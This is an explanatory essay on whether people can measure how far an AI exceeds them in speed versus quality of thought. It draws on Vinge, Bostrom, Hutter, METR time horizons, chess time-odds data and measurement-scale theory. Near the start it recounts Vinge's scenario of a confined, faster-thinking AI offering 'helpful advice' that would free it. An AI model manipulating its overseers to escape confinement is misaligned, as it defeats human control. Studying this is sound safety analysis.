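# Can humans measure how much smarter a machine is than they are?

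## The claim and the argument behind it

People can compare a machine with themselves by how fast it works and by how well it thinks. Comparing speed is easy. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant, and a stopwatch can measure the difference. Comparing ability was also manageable while machines did worse than people, because people could set the questions and mark the answers. AI systems now outdo most or all people in some domains, which has revived an old worry that humans can measure how much faster a machine is than they are, but not how much smarter.

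Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, reports a friend's worry that AI is going to be smarter than people and "we're not going to know how much smarter". Until now testers have measured AI against human norms such as the SAT and the bar exam. The post takes that method to its limit in mathematics. IQ scores are defined to follow a bell curve, so the rarity of an achievement can be converted into an equivalent score. About one person in six scores above 115, and one in 750 above 145. Qualifying for the AIME, a national mathematics contest, is equivalent to a score of 144, and about 7,000 Americans do so each year. A place on the six-person US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad is equivalent to 170, and a perfect Olympiad score, which one American achieves every two years or so, to 177.

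In July 2026, AI systems got perfect scores under the official grading. Canary Institute concludes that their "Math IQ" is at least 177. The method cannot set an upper limit because the contest cannot distinguish between players who are strong enough to get a perfect score, and there is no larger human population in which to look for a rarer achievement.

The question became practical on November 30, 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Enforcing such limits requires an estimate of how far a system exceeds people. For this, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

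### Faster and better

The distinction behind the claim goes back at least to Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was asking whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He argued that if you were the prisoner and your masters thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. Vinge called a mind that works like a human mind but much faster weakly superhuman.

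Vinge thought strong superhumanity would be more than speed, but he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought not, though he allowed that a dog's mind might do better if someone had first cleverly rewired it. His two cases show the asymmetry at issue here, because he gives a number, a million, for the fast mind but only an analogy for the better one.

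The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", and a quality superintelligence as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom also describes a collective form, in which many smaller intellects together outperform any existing system. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the book, explains quality as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whether or not the system also does ordinary human tasks better or faster. The notes compare this with baking, where one baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

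A mind with a speed advantage does the same thinking in less time, while a mind with a quality advantage reaches results the slower mind would not reach by the same steps. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* supports this distinction with the everyday observation that one person will pass plenty of tests that another would never pass, even with unlimited time.

Speed and intelligence are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter pointed out that if you speed up an agent but not its surroundings, it has more time to think between events, so it should make better decisions. Those decisions look more intelligent from outside, and in a contest against the clock the effect is the same as if they were. Hutter concluded that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is not trivial.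 The distinction is clearest when there is no time pressure, as with the dog and its thousand years.

People who want to convey what a superhuman machine would be like often describe its speed. In the Modern Wisdom interview *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (October 2025), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a video that shows people on a subway platform as they would look to a mind running about a thousand times faster. The people barely move. He said you can sometimes get across to someone that a machine will think much faster even before you introduce the idea of a higher quality of thought.

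The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, follows the same order. Its page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* starts with hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even on the generous assumption that it takes a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a human. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a forecast, and a reader who rejects the assumption can recalculate with another number. They add that this speedup comes before any improvement in the quality of the machine's cognition. They give no figure for quality, and it is hard to see what such a figure would measure.

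### Three questions about one gap

Suppose a club chess player is watching a grandmaster. The club player is the observer, the weaker party who is trying to estimate the stronger party's ability. The difference in ability between them is the gap. A gap can be in a specific domain or in general ability, and the two can differ widely, since the grandmaster may be bad at algebra. The grandmaster's moves are choices, and the win, draw or loss that results is an outcome, which the club player can see for himself.

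The club player can find out whether the grandmaster is stronger by watching who wins, or by playing him and losing.

He might also want to know by how much, but he can learn little about that from his own games. If he plays ten games against the grandmaster and ten against the world champion, he will very likely lose all twenty, and the identical scores will not show the difference between the two opponents.

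Or the club player might want to know what makes the grandmaster better. The grandmaster makes a quiet pawn move. The club player cannot see the point of it, but it decides the game fifteen moves later. He may work out why that evening, or he may never work it out.

Measuring how much stronger a player is, understanding his moves and predicting the result are separate abilities, and a person can have one without the others. A club player can look up his own rating and a grandmaster's, and so put a number on the gap, without understanding a single move. He can also fully understand the grandmaster's explanation of one idea and still not know how many more such ideas there are. And he can be sure of the result without being able to predict the next move, which writers on AI call Vingean uncertainty. The claim about machines concerns the size of the gap. Evidence that nobody can follow a machine's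 reasoning does not establish this claim, because people may still be able to put a number on the gap. Nor is the claim refuted if the machine keeps winning, since that shows only which of the two is stronger.

### The argument in five steps

The writers above supply most of the pieces of an argument for the claim. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Speed has a unit, and any observer can read it off a clock.
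2. Intelligence has no such unit.
3. So an observer must judge the gap from the machine's choices.
4. An observer can judge choices only up to the observer's own ability.
5. So beyond that point the observer cannot say how large the gap is.

The premise about speed looks the safest, because a clock works equally well whoever uses it. It still has limits. Hutter imagined a society of software minds that keeps accelerating while ordinary humans watch from outside. At first the humans could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until their recording equipment could no longer keep up. This limit comes from the instruments, so a smarter observer with the same equipment would do no better. The premise also requires both parties to do the same task. If the slower mind never finishes, the ratio of their times can't be calculated.

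The premise that intelligence has no unit rests partly on the difficulty of saying what "twice as smart" would mean. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person thinking and acting ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, and ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one, but it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. Test scores do not obviously provide a unit either. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* compares scores on AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, to a funhouse mirror because they stretch some regions of ability and compress others.

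Hutter uses chess to show how the choice of scale changes the relative size of the gaps between programs. Suppose every program is scored between 0 and 1, with 1 for perfect play, and each score *I* is then replaced with 1/(1 − *I*). Programs at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 move to 2, 10 and 100. Their order stays the same, but the larger gap is between the two weaker programs on the original scale (0.4, against 0.09) and between the two stronger ones on the new scale (90, against 8). Hutter found the original scale more plausible, but he based this on an intuition about how much a small step should count.

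Critics of the premise can point to a theoretical unit of intelligence. Hutter and Shane Legg defined a universal score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-authored, uses this score to argue that machine intelligence forms a continuum running well past the human level. But the report calls the measure hypothetical and says its use of it is not literal, and the agent that would achieve the highest possible score is incomputable. For a usable threshold for superintelligence, the report compares the machine with people instead. The machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in less time, "say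 by a factor of 10 or more". The threshold doesn't specify by how much the machine's ability must exceed that of the experts.

All of this is compatible with one mind being smarter than another. Yudkowsky and Soares answer no in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, but they also say there is a clear, qualitative gap between humans and chimpanzees. Both statements can be true, since ranking minds by intelligence does not require a unit.

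The argument is weakest where it moves from "no unit" to "judge the choices", because it overlooks outcomes. The club player who cannot grade a grandmaster's moves can still count wins, and chess ratings are calculated from results alone. A defender of this step has to add that the observer cannot rely on outcomes either. This claim has some support. The twenty lost games and the perfect Olympiad score are both outcomes that stop being informative at the top, and others, such as the effects of a long-range plan, may arrive too late to be useful. But these are further claims, and each needs its own evidence.

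*Measuring ASI*, a February 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), states the observer's limits most plainly. People test AI with questions they can already answer, so their tests "cap out" at what humans know. The essay proposes that the machine test humans instead. A superintelligence should be able to write questions that human experts cannot answer even with their usual tools, and supply answers that people can easily understand and verify. But anyone can multiply two enormous prime numbers and challenge others to recover them from the product, which takes knowledge of the secret rather than great intelligence. So the essay later added a condition that the machine must be able to solve its own test without the answer key. When two leading models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to write the exam, they fell back on questions that relied on this trick. Claude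 then failed to state a correct rule for its own word puzzle.

By July, Canary Institute judged that several AI results in mathematics did meet the standard of being clean to pose, hard to answer and easy to verify. One was the disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. These results count against the premise that observers can judge only up to their own ability, at least if it means that they cannot recognise a right answer they could not have found. The results do not refute a weaker reading of it, because an observer who checks a correct answer learns that the machine got somewhere people had not, but not how close it was to its limit. The essay's exam also leaves that unmeasured, since it aims only to settle whether a system is superintelligent.

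Hutter reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He wrote that outsiders would notice a speedup and possibly an increase of intelligence "up to a certain point", but that an intelligence explosion beyond that might be unobservable. One of his reasons comes from information theory. Intelligent agents have good reason to compress what they store, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, so a society of ever more intelligent minds might look more and more like noise from outside. Observers might then not recognise it as intelligence at all, let alone measure how far it exceeded their own.

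How soon an observer reaches that point depends on how far intelligence can exceed human ability, which the five steps do not establish. Hutter considered whether intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it. Machines near the limit would then differ from people mostly in speed and in how much information they had, and people could understand what was happening by watching a recording in slow motion. He doubted that humans are that close but said he could not rule it out.

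## How speed is measured, and whether skill can be expressed as time

Yudkowsky and Soares calculated their factor of 10,000 for the speed of a digital mind from the speeds of transistors and neurons, without timing anything. They allowed a thousand transistor operations in a row for each neural spike. At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would do a year of human thought in about 53 minutes.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain where the thousand comes from. They start with a crude model in which every neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuitry computes which neurons fire next. This device would run at full transistor speed, but it probably would not do the work of a brain, because real spikes vary in strength and speed. It also could not learn, because its wiring never changes. So they allow hundreds of transistors to represent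 the state of one neuron, and they suppose that this state has to change a thousand times in sequence for each spike, with each change depending on the ones before. They count only sequential steps, because steps that can run in parallel need more hardware but no more time. The estimate covers passing on a spike but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how many transistors that computation takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

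The researcher Ege Erdil had already objected to this kind of reasoning in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Erdil pointed out that the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, does nothing useful in one tick of its clock, which ticks 1.41 billion times a second. The chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to perform any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, and about 100 microseconds to perform one efficiently. A typical language model of the time had around 100 layers with at least two such multiplications in each, and each multiplication had to wait for the one before. That adds up to 20 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word), or 50 tokens a second.

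Erdil estimated that the machine writes about 20 words a second, against perhaps one for a person typing quickly, which makes it about 20 times faster. Erdil also estimated that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. A single figure for how much faster machines think would have to cover both tasks.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Erdil described the chips and models then in use, while Yudkowsky and Soares asked what physics allows. An engineer who read Erdil's post proposed giving every connection in the network its own circuit, which would make the model about a million times faster than a brain but would need over 2,000 times as much hardware. Erdil replied that a single chip big enough for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit its clock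 to roughly 300,000 ticks a second. That would be 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer answered that designers would use thousands of small chips with optical links between them. Nobody has built the machine, so its speed remains an estimate, as does the figure of 10,000.

### The same result in less time

Comparing speeds requires judging results as well as timing them. Erdil noted that developers can make a language model faster by removing layers, which makes its text worse, and that GPT-3.5 took less time per token than the more capable GPT-4. A program that printed random letters would be faster than both. A machine is ten times faster than a person if it produces the same result in a tenth of the time, and somebody has to decide whether the results are the same.

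Comparing a machine's speed with a person's requires checking that their work is equally good. This is trivial for multiplication, but a legal brief or a research plan needs a judge skilled enough to notice whether the quicker version is worse or better. If a machine writes a superb proof in a day and a mathematician writes a clumsy proof of a weaker theorem in a year, calling the machine 365 times faster would be misleading, because the mathematician never produced what the machine did.

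This weakens the first step of the argument. Speed has a unit and any observer can read a clock, but comparing the speeds of a human and a machine also requires judging the quality of their answers. The step holds if the observer can check those answers, but otherwise he may be no better able to measure the speed advantage than the quality advantage.

Speeds can be compared when quality is equal, and this suggests a way to measure a gap in skill. An observer can give the weaker party more and more time until its results match those of the stronger one. The factor by which the time had to increase then measures the gap in a unit everyone understands.

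### Time odds in chess

Chess players have long evened out games between unequal opponents by giving the stronger one less time on the clock, which is called time odds. Computers make the method precise because a program can play thousands of games at any time limit. Erdil gave the example of a chess program on an ordinary computer in 1997, which could reach the level of the best human players only if it had orders of magnitude more time to think than they did. The exact factor would have measured how far behind the program was.

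*time odds matches*, a set of results on the website of the chess program Rebel, shows how much extra time improves play. The tester matched Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, two of the strongest programs of 2021, against themselves at different speeds, from one second a move to sixteen. The results are Elo ratings, which are computed from wins, draws and losses so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player who is *d* points ahead has a predicted score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Stockfish gained 37 points when its time rose from one second to two, which gives a predicted score of about 55%, with 50% being even. The table gives the predicted score of the side with twice as much time.

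| Time per move | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds against 1 | 55.3% | 57.9% |
| 4 seconds against 2 | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| 8 seconds against 4 | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| 16 seconds against 8 | 53.9% | 54.9% |

With sixteen times as much time, Stockfish would score 66% against itself at one second, and Dragon would score 74%. Extra time therefore increases skill, but Dragon gained less with every doubling, and Stockfish gained less at long times than at short ones.

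Draws account for part of this. In *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (2021), a forum thread about the experiment, one participant noted that 85% of the games were drawn even at the fastest speed, which would keep the rating gains small however lopsided the remaining games were. If 85 games in 100 are drawn and the slower side scores 55.3%, it wins about 13 and loses about 2. Even if it won all 15 decisive games, it would score only 57.5%. In March 2026, in the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) put the gain from doubling a top program's speed at almost nothing, compared with something like 70 rating points, or a 60% score, in the past.

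When returns shrink, a moderate difference in rating can correspond to an enormous factor in time, or to no factor at all. On average, each doubling of Dragon's time gained about 15% fewer points than the last. If this continued forever, all further doublings together would add less than 200 points, and Dragon with unlimited time would score roughly 75% against Dragon with sixteen seconds. Against an opponent stronger than that, no amount of extra time would make the match even. Four measurements are far too few to establish such a limit, and because chess has a finite number of positions, a program with unlimited time and memory would eventually play perfectly.

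There is less evidence about people. Another commenter on Erdil's post wrote that programs beat humans at every time limit, with the possible exception of correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. People in computer chess seemed to think that the best correspondence players could still beat the programs. But those players use chess programs, so their results do not show how well an unaided person plays with more time.

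### Human time as a ruler

The best-known attempt to express AI ability as time comes from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The measure uses human time as a scale of difficulty and does not show how long the AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

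The procedure begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can mark the result. Each also has to be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one and finish in an hour.

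METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can under the same conditions as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Because these people start each task without prior context, METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert already familiar with the work would need.

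Next, METR runs the AI agent about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve describes how the chance of success falls as the human time *t* grows. In Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR also reads off the point where the curve crosses 80%, which lies at shorter tasks.

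A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original task set. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore only partly predicts how hard it is for the machine.

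### Running out of tasks

In the 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, reached 320 minutes on the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, with an uncertainty interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

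Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that it was "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in that range. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

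The intervals widen because METR can find the point where a model fails half the time only if it has tasks that the model fails. January's set had 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR said that few tasks were left that the latest models could not do. Increasing the number of these long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. January's set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

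This ceiling is a limit of the test. METR can raise it by writing longer tasks, but people then have to be timed doing them. People had completed and been timed on only five of the 31 long tasks. METR relied on estimates for the others, so the top of the scale was partly guesswork.

METR released a new version with much longer tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, gives a horizon of about one human working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

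METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. As Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It would be odd to describe these failures as a short time horizon, because nothing suggests that the models would have designed a useful test if the job took people ten minutes less.

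Outside the test set, a horizon can be far shorter. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real work AI can do, because tasks that a program can mark are cleaner than most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers research tasks inside the company, provides good evidence of a gap. In October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% point at a few hours, compared with a week on METR's new set. Success also varied by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR says that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably span several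 orders of magnitude.

The most telling difficulty is that METR's average includes only the human testers who succeeded. According to the review, some testers gave up, some submitted wrong answers, and some ran out of time after eight hours. So a task that every tester finishes in four hours counts as equally long as one that only a fifth of testers finish in four hours, although the second is harder.

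One remedy is to compare success rates directly and find the task length at which the AI's curve crosses the humans' curve. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* did this for Opus 4.5 and got the figure in its title, about 840,000 years. Nobody thinks that Opus 4.5 could do a job that long. The figure is so large because the two curves are nearly parallel and cross only at extremely long tasks. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the crossing point drops to 35.9 minutes. A method that can give either figure for the same model does not measure the gap between the AI and humans, at least while the human results are this sparse.

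### Ability as a speed-up

Ability can also be expressed as time by measuring how much faster people work with the machine's help. METR tried this on a large scale at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff, and on November 5 they published their assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

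METR's main conclusion, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings as much progress as about two years did before, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

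This is a time-odds measurement in which Anthropic's past self is the weaker player. It depends on the index, because "twice the progress" is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reservations from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's team disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Outsiders cannot settle these disagreements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

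Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people had put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the company's gain. The two figures are less contradictory than they look, because if AI made half of a project 12 times faster and left the other half alone, the project would go only about 1.8 times faster.

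Measures of speed can also easily count the wrong thing. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for a fourfold speed-up: the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who could all magically do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents were worth 100 without them, a gain of about 1.7 times per person.

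All these numbers measure how useful the AI is to people, not the gap in ability between the AI and people. A tireless assistant who is worse than its employer at everything can still double what the employer gets done, and METR was told that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from assistance rather than fully autonomous work. A speed-up also counts only results that people would eventually have reached. If a machine found something its users would never have found, there would be no human time to compare with the machine's.

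### Tasks that no extra time would finish

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a distinction that helps show where this failure occurs. A system's direct reach is what it can do by its own thinking, and its indirect reach also includes what it can do by first building the tools, technology or successors it needs. Bostrom argued that speed, collective and quality superintelligence have the same indirect reach, since any of them could in time build the others. Present-day humans share that indirect reach if they can eventually build any of the three. The three forms differ in direct reach, and Bostrom thought a quality superintelligence could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, outside the direct reach of a mind that is merely fast.

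A time factor therefore depends on what the weaker party is allowed to do with the extra time. If the club player has a year to answer the grandmaster's quiet pawn move but must work it out in his head, he may still not find the right reply, so there may be no time factor at all. If he is allowed to build tools, he can spend the year learning to program and writing a chess engine that easily beats the grandmaster, but the resulting factor measures how long it takes to write a chess engine.

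In principle, even direct reach does not always impose a limit, because an observer who can verify an answer could try every possible answer in order until he found the right one. A clerk could eventually prove any theorem that has a formal proof by writing out all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checking each. Every such task has a finite time factor, but it is usually so large that the universe would end before the clerk finished. Few people would want to call a machine 10^1000 times smarter than the clerk because it found a proof of moderate length.

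A searcher who cannot recognise the right answer will pass over it and never finish. Today's models are close to this position when they try to design a useful test for AI. In METR's original experiment, the models had no time limit and a generous allowance of text, and could fail only by submitting a wrong answer. They stopped because they mistook wrong answers for right ones, which more time would not have fixed.

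These measurements cannot show whether some ideas are permanently beyond humans. METR stops the clock at eight hours, so its timings don't distinguish a tester who would have finished in the ninth hour from one who would never have finished.

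## What kind of scale intelligence can be placed on

The second step of the argument is that intelligence has no unit. Psychologists were arguing about what can have a unit long before AI systems existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle whether human sensations, such as how loud a tone seems, can be measured. After seven years its nineteen members still disagreed. One maintained that any law relating a sensation to its cause was meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add one sensation to another.

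Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who had helped devise the loudness scale that the committee used as its test case, proposed a solution in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He suggested that measuring something means assigning numbers to it according to a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on which changes you can make to the numbers and still use the scale for everything you used it for before.

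### Order, differences and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which, with talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. The scale would work just as well if diamond were numbered 50, because diamond would still rank above corundum. The step from 9 to 10 therefore doesn't measure how much harder diamond is. In tests that press a point into each mineral, diamond is several times harder than corundum.

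On an interval scale, differences mean something too. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where both are rises of 18 degrees. Only a formula of the form *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, preserves the order of the numbers and the comparisons between their differences. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit has this form. Ratios are not meaningful on an interval scale, because its zero is a convention. It is wrong to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

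A ratio scale has a zero that isn't set by convention. No plank is shorter than zero metres, and a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Temperature has a ratio scale in kelvins, where 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so 20 degrees is about 3.5% hotter than 10. Stevens put dates on an interval scale, because people choose where calendars start, and periods of time on a ratio scale. It makes sense to call one process "ten times faster" than another because periods of time have a ratio scale.

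Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal. He wrote that they are meant to approximate interval scales and can be used without defining zero intelligence. But saying that a machine is "twice as smart" as a person requires a defined zero.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to its revival as a guide for designing statistical software because its users had not dealt with earlier criticisms. Stevens conceded that psychologists got useful results by averaging ordinal scores, although strictly they should not average them. The dispute is about which calculations are worth making, and a psychologist with good reasons to average IQ scores may still have no grounds for calling one person twice as smart as another.

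### IQ is a rank

An IQ score starts as a count of right answers. In the classical procedure, testers give the same questions to a large sample of people and work out what share of the sample each person beats. They then find the point on a bell curve that has the same share below it. If that point is *z* standard deviations from the middle, the IQ is 100 + 15*z*. Someone who beats 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the middle and gets 115.

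The IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If testers had chosen 500 and 100 instead, a person with an IQ of 140 would score 767, and a person with an IQ of 70 would score 300. The first person's score is twice the second's on the IQ scale and more than two and a half times the second's on the other scale, although neither person has changed.

The differences between scores depend on a convention too. Going from 85 to 100 takes a person past 34% of the population, and going from 130 to 145 past about 2%. Both are steps of 15 points because testers decided to spread the ranks along a bell curve. A differently shaped curve would make the steps unequal without changing anyone's rank. Stevens seems to have been unsure how to classify such scores. In a 1959 table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, he put raw test scores under ordinal scales, and standard scores,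 which include IQ scores, under interval scales with a question mark.

### Where a "Math IQ" stops

Canary Institute got its "Math IQ" of 177 by running this procedure backwards. About 4.1 million Americans are born each year, so one perfect Olympiad score every two years works out to roughly one person in 8 million. On a bell curve, that share lies more than 5.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 100 + 15 × 5.16 is about 177. By this reckoning, about 40 people in the United States are at the level of the AI systems that got perfect scores in July 2026, while Canary Institute's estimate is at most 50.

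The count behind a Math IQ includes everyone who never tried the Olympiad. Only school students can enter, and most of them never train for it, so a perfect score is rare partly because few people have the interest and the coaching. If every teenager trained for years, more of them would get perfect scores, and the Math IQ of a machine with a perfect score would fall.

The differences between scores also don't show how quickly machines are improving. According to Canary Institute, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was one point short of a gold medal in 2024, which put it level with a member of the US team, at 170. Gemini Deep Think reached gold in 2025, at 171, and systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got the first perfect scores in 2026, at 177. AI therefore gained one point on this scale in the first year and six in the second, but the first gain was only one point because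 six Americans a year make the team and about five win gold.

Even if a test had no perfect score, the number of people would limit how high IQ can go, because IQ describes a person's rank in a population. A living person can be at most one in about 8 billion, which is 6.33 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 195. Counting all of the roughly 117 billion people who have ever lived raises the limit only to about 201. An IQ of 250 would belong to one person in about 10^23, far more people than have ever lived, so nobody could hold that rank.

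A machine that settles a question no human had settled, such as the Jacobian conjecture, has no human equals to count. Putting zero people into the formula gives an infinite IQ, which nobody would accept as a measurement. Zero is probably also the wrong number, since a mathematician might have found the same counterexample with a few more years or more luck.

Ranking can show that a machine has passed every human, but not by how much. If people had no tape measures and could compare heights only by standing back to back, they could still rank everyone, fit the ranks to a bell curve and give each person a height quotient, much as IQ scores are made. The tallest person alive would get 195, and a giraffe and an oak tree would both get "more than 195". Only a tape measure would show that the giraffe is about twice as tall as the tallest person and the oak several times as tall as the giraffe.

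### One quantity or many

A tape measure works because height is a single quantity, and several critics deny that intelligence is one. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in "The Betterness Explosion", a June 2011 blog post that parodies the idea of an intelligence explosion. Hanson imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to improve everything, including the theory. The idea is absurd because a better car and a better cup of tea have little in common except that people prefer them. Hanson thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same kind of thing. The comparison is unfair if mental abilities share machinery in a way that cars and tea do not, which is an empirical question.

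In a counterargument that Canary Institute links below its post, Gabriel Alfour argues that AI has no coherent IQ or general factor of ability. The history of AI lends this some support. Computers beat the world chess champion decades before they could hold a conversation, whereas children learn to talk before they learn chess. Animals can also surpass humans at particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's observation that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do.

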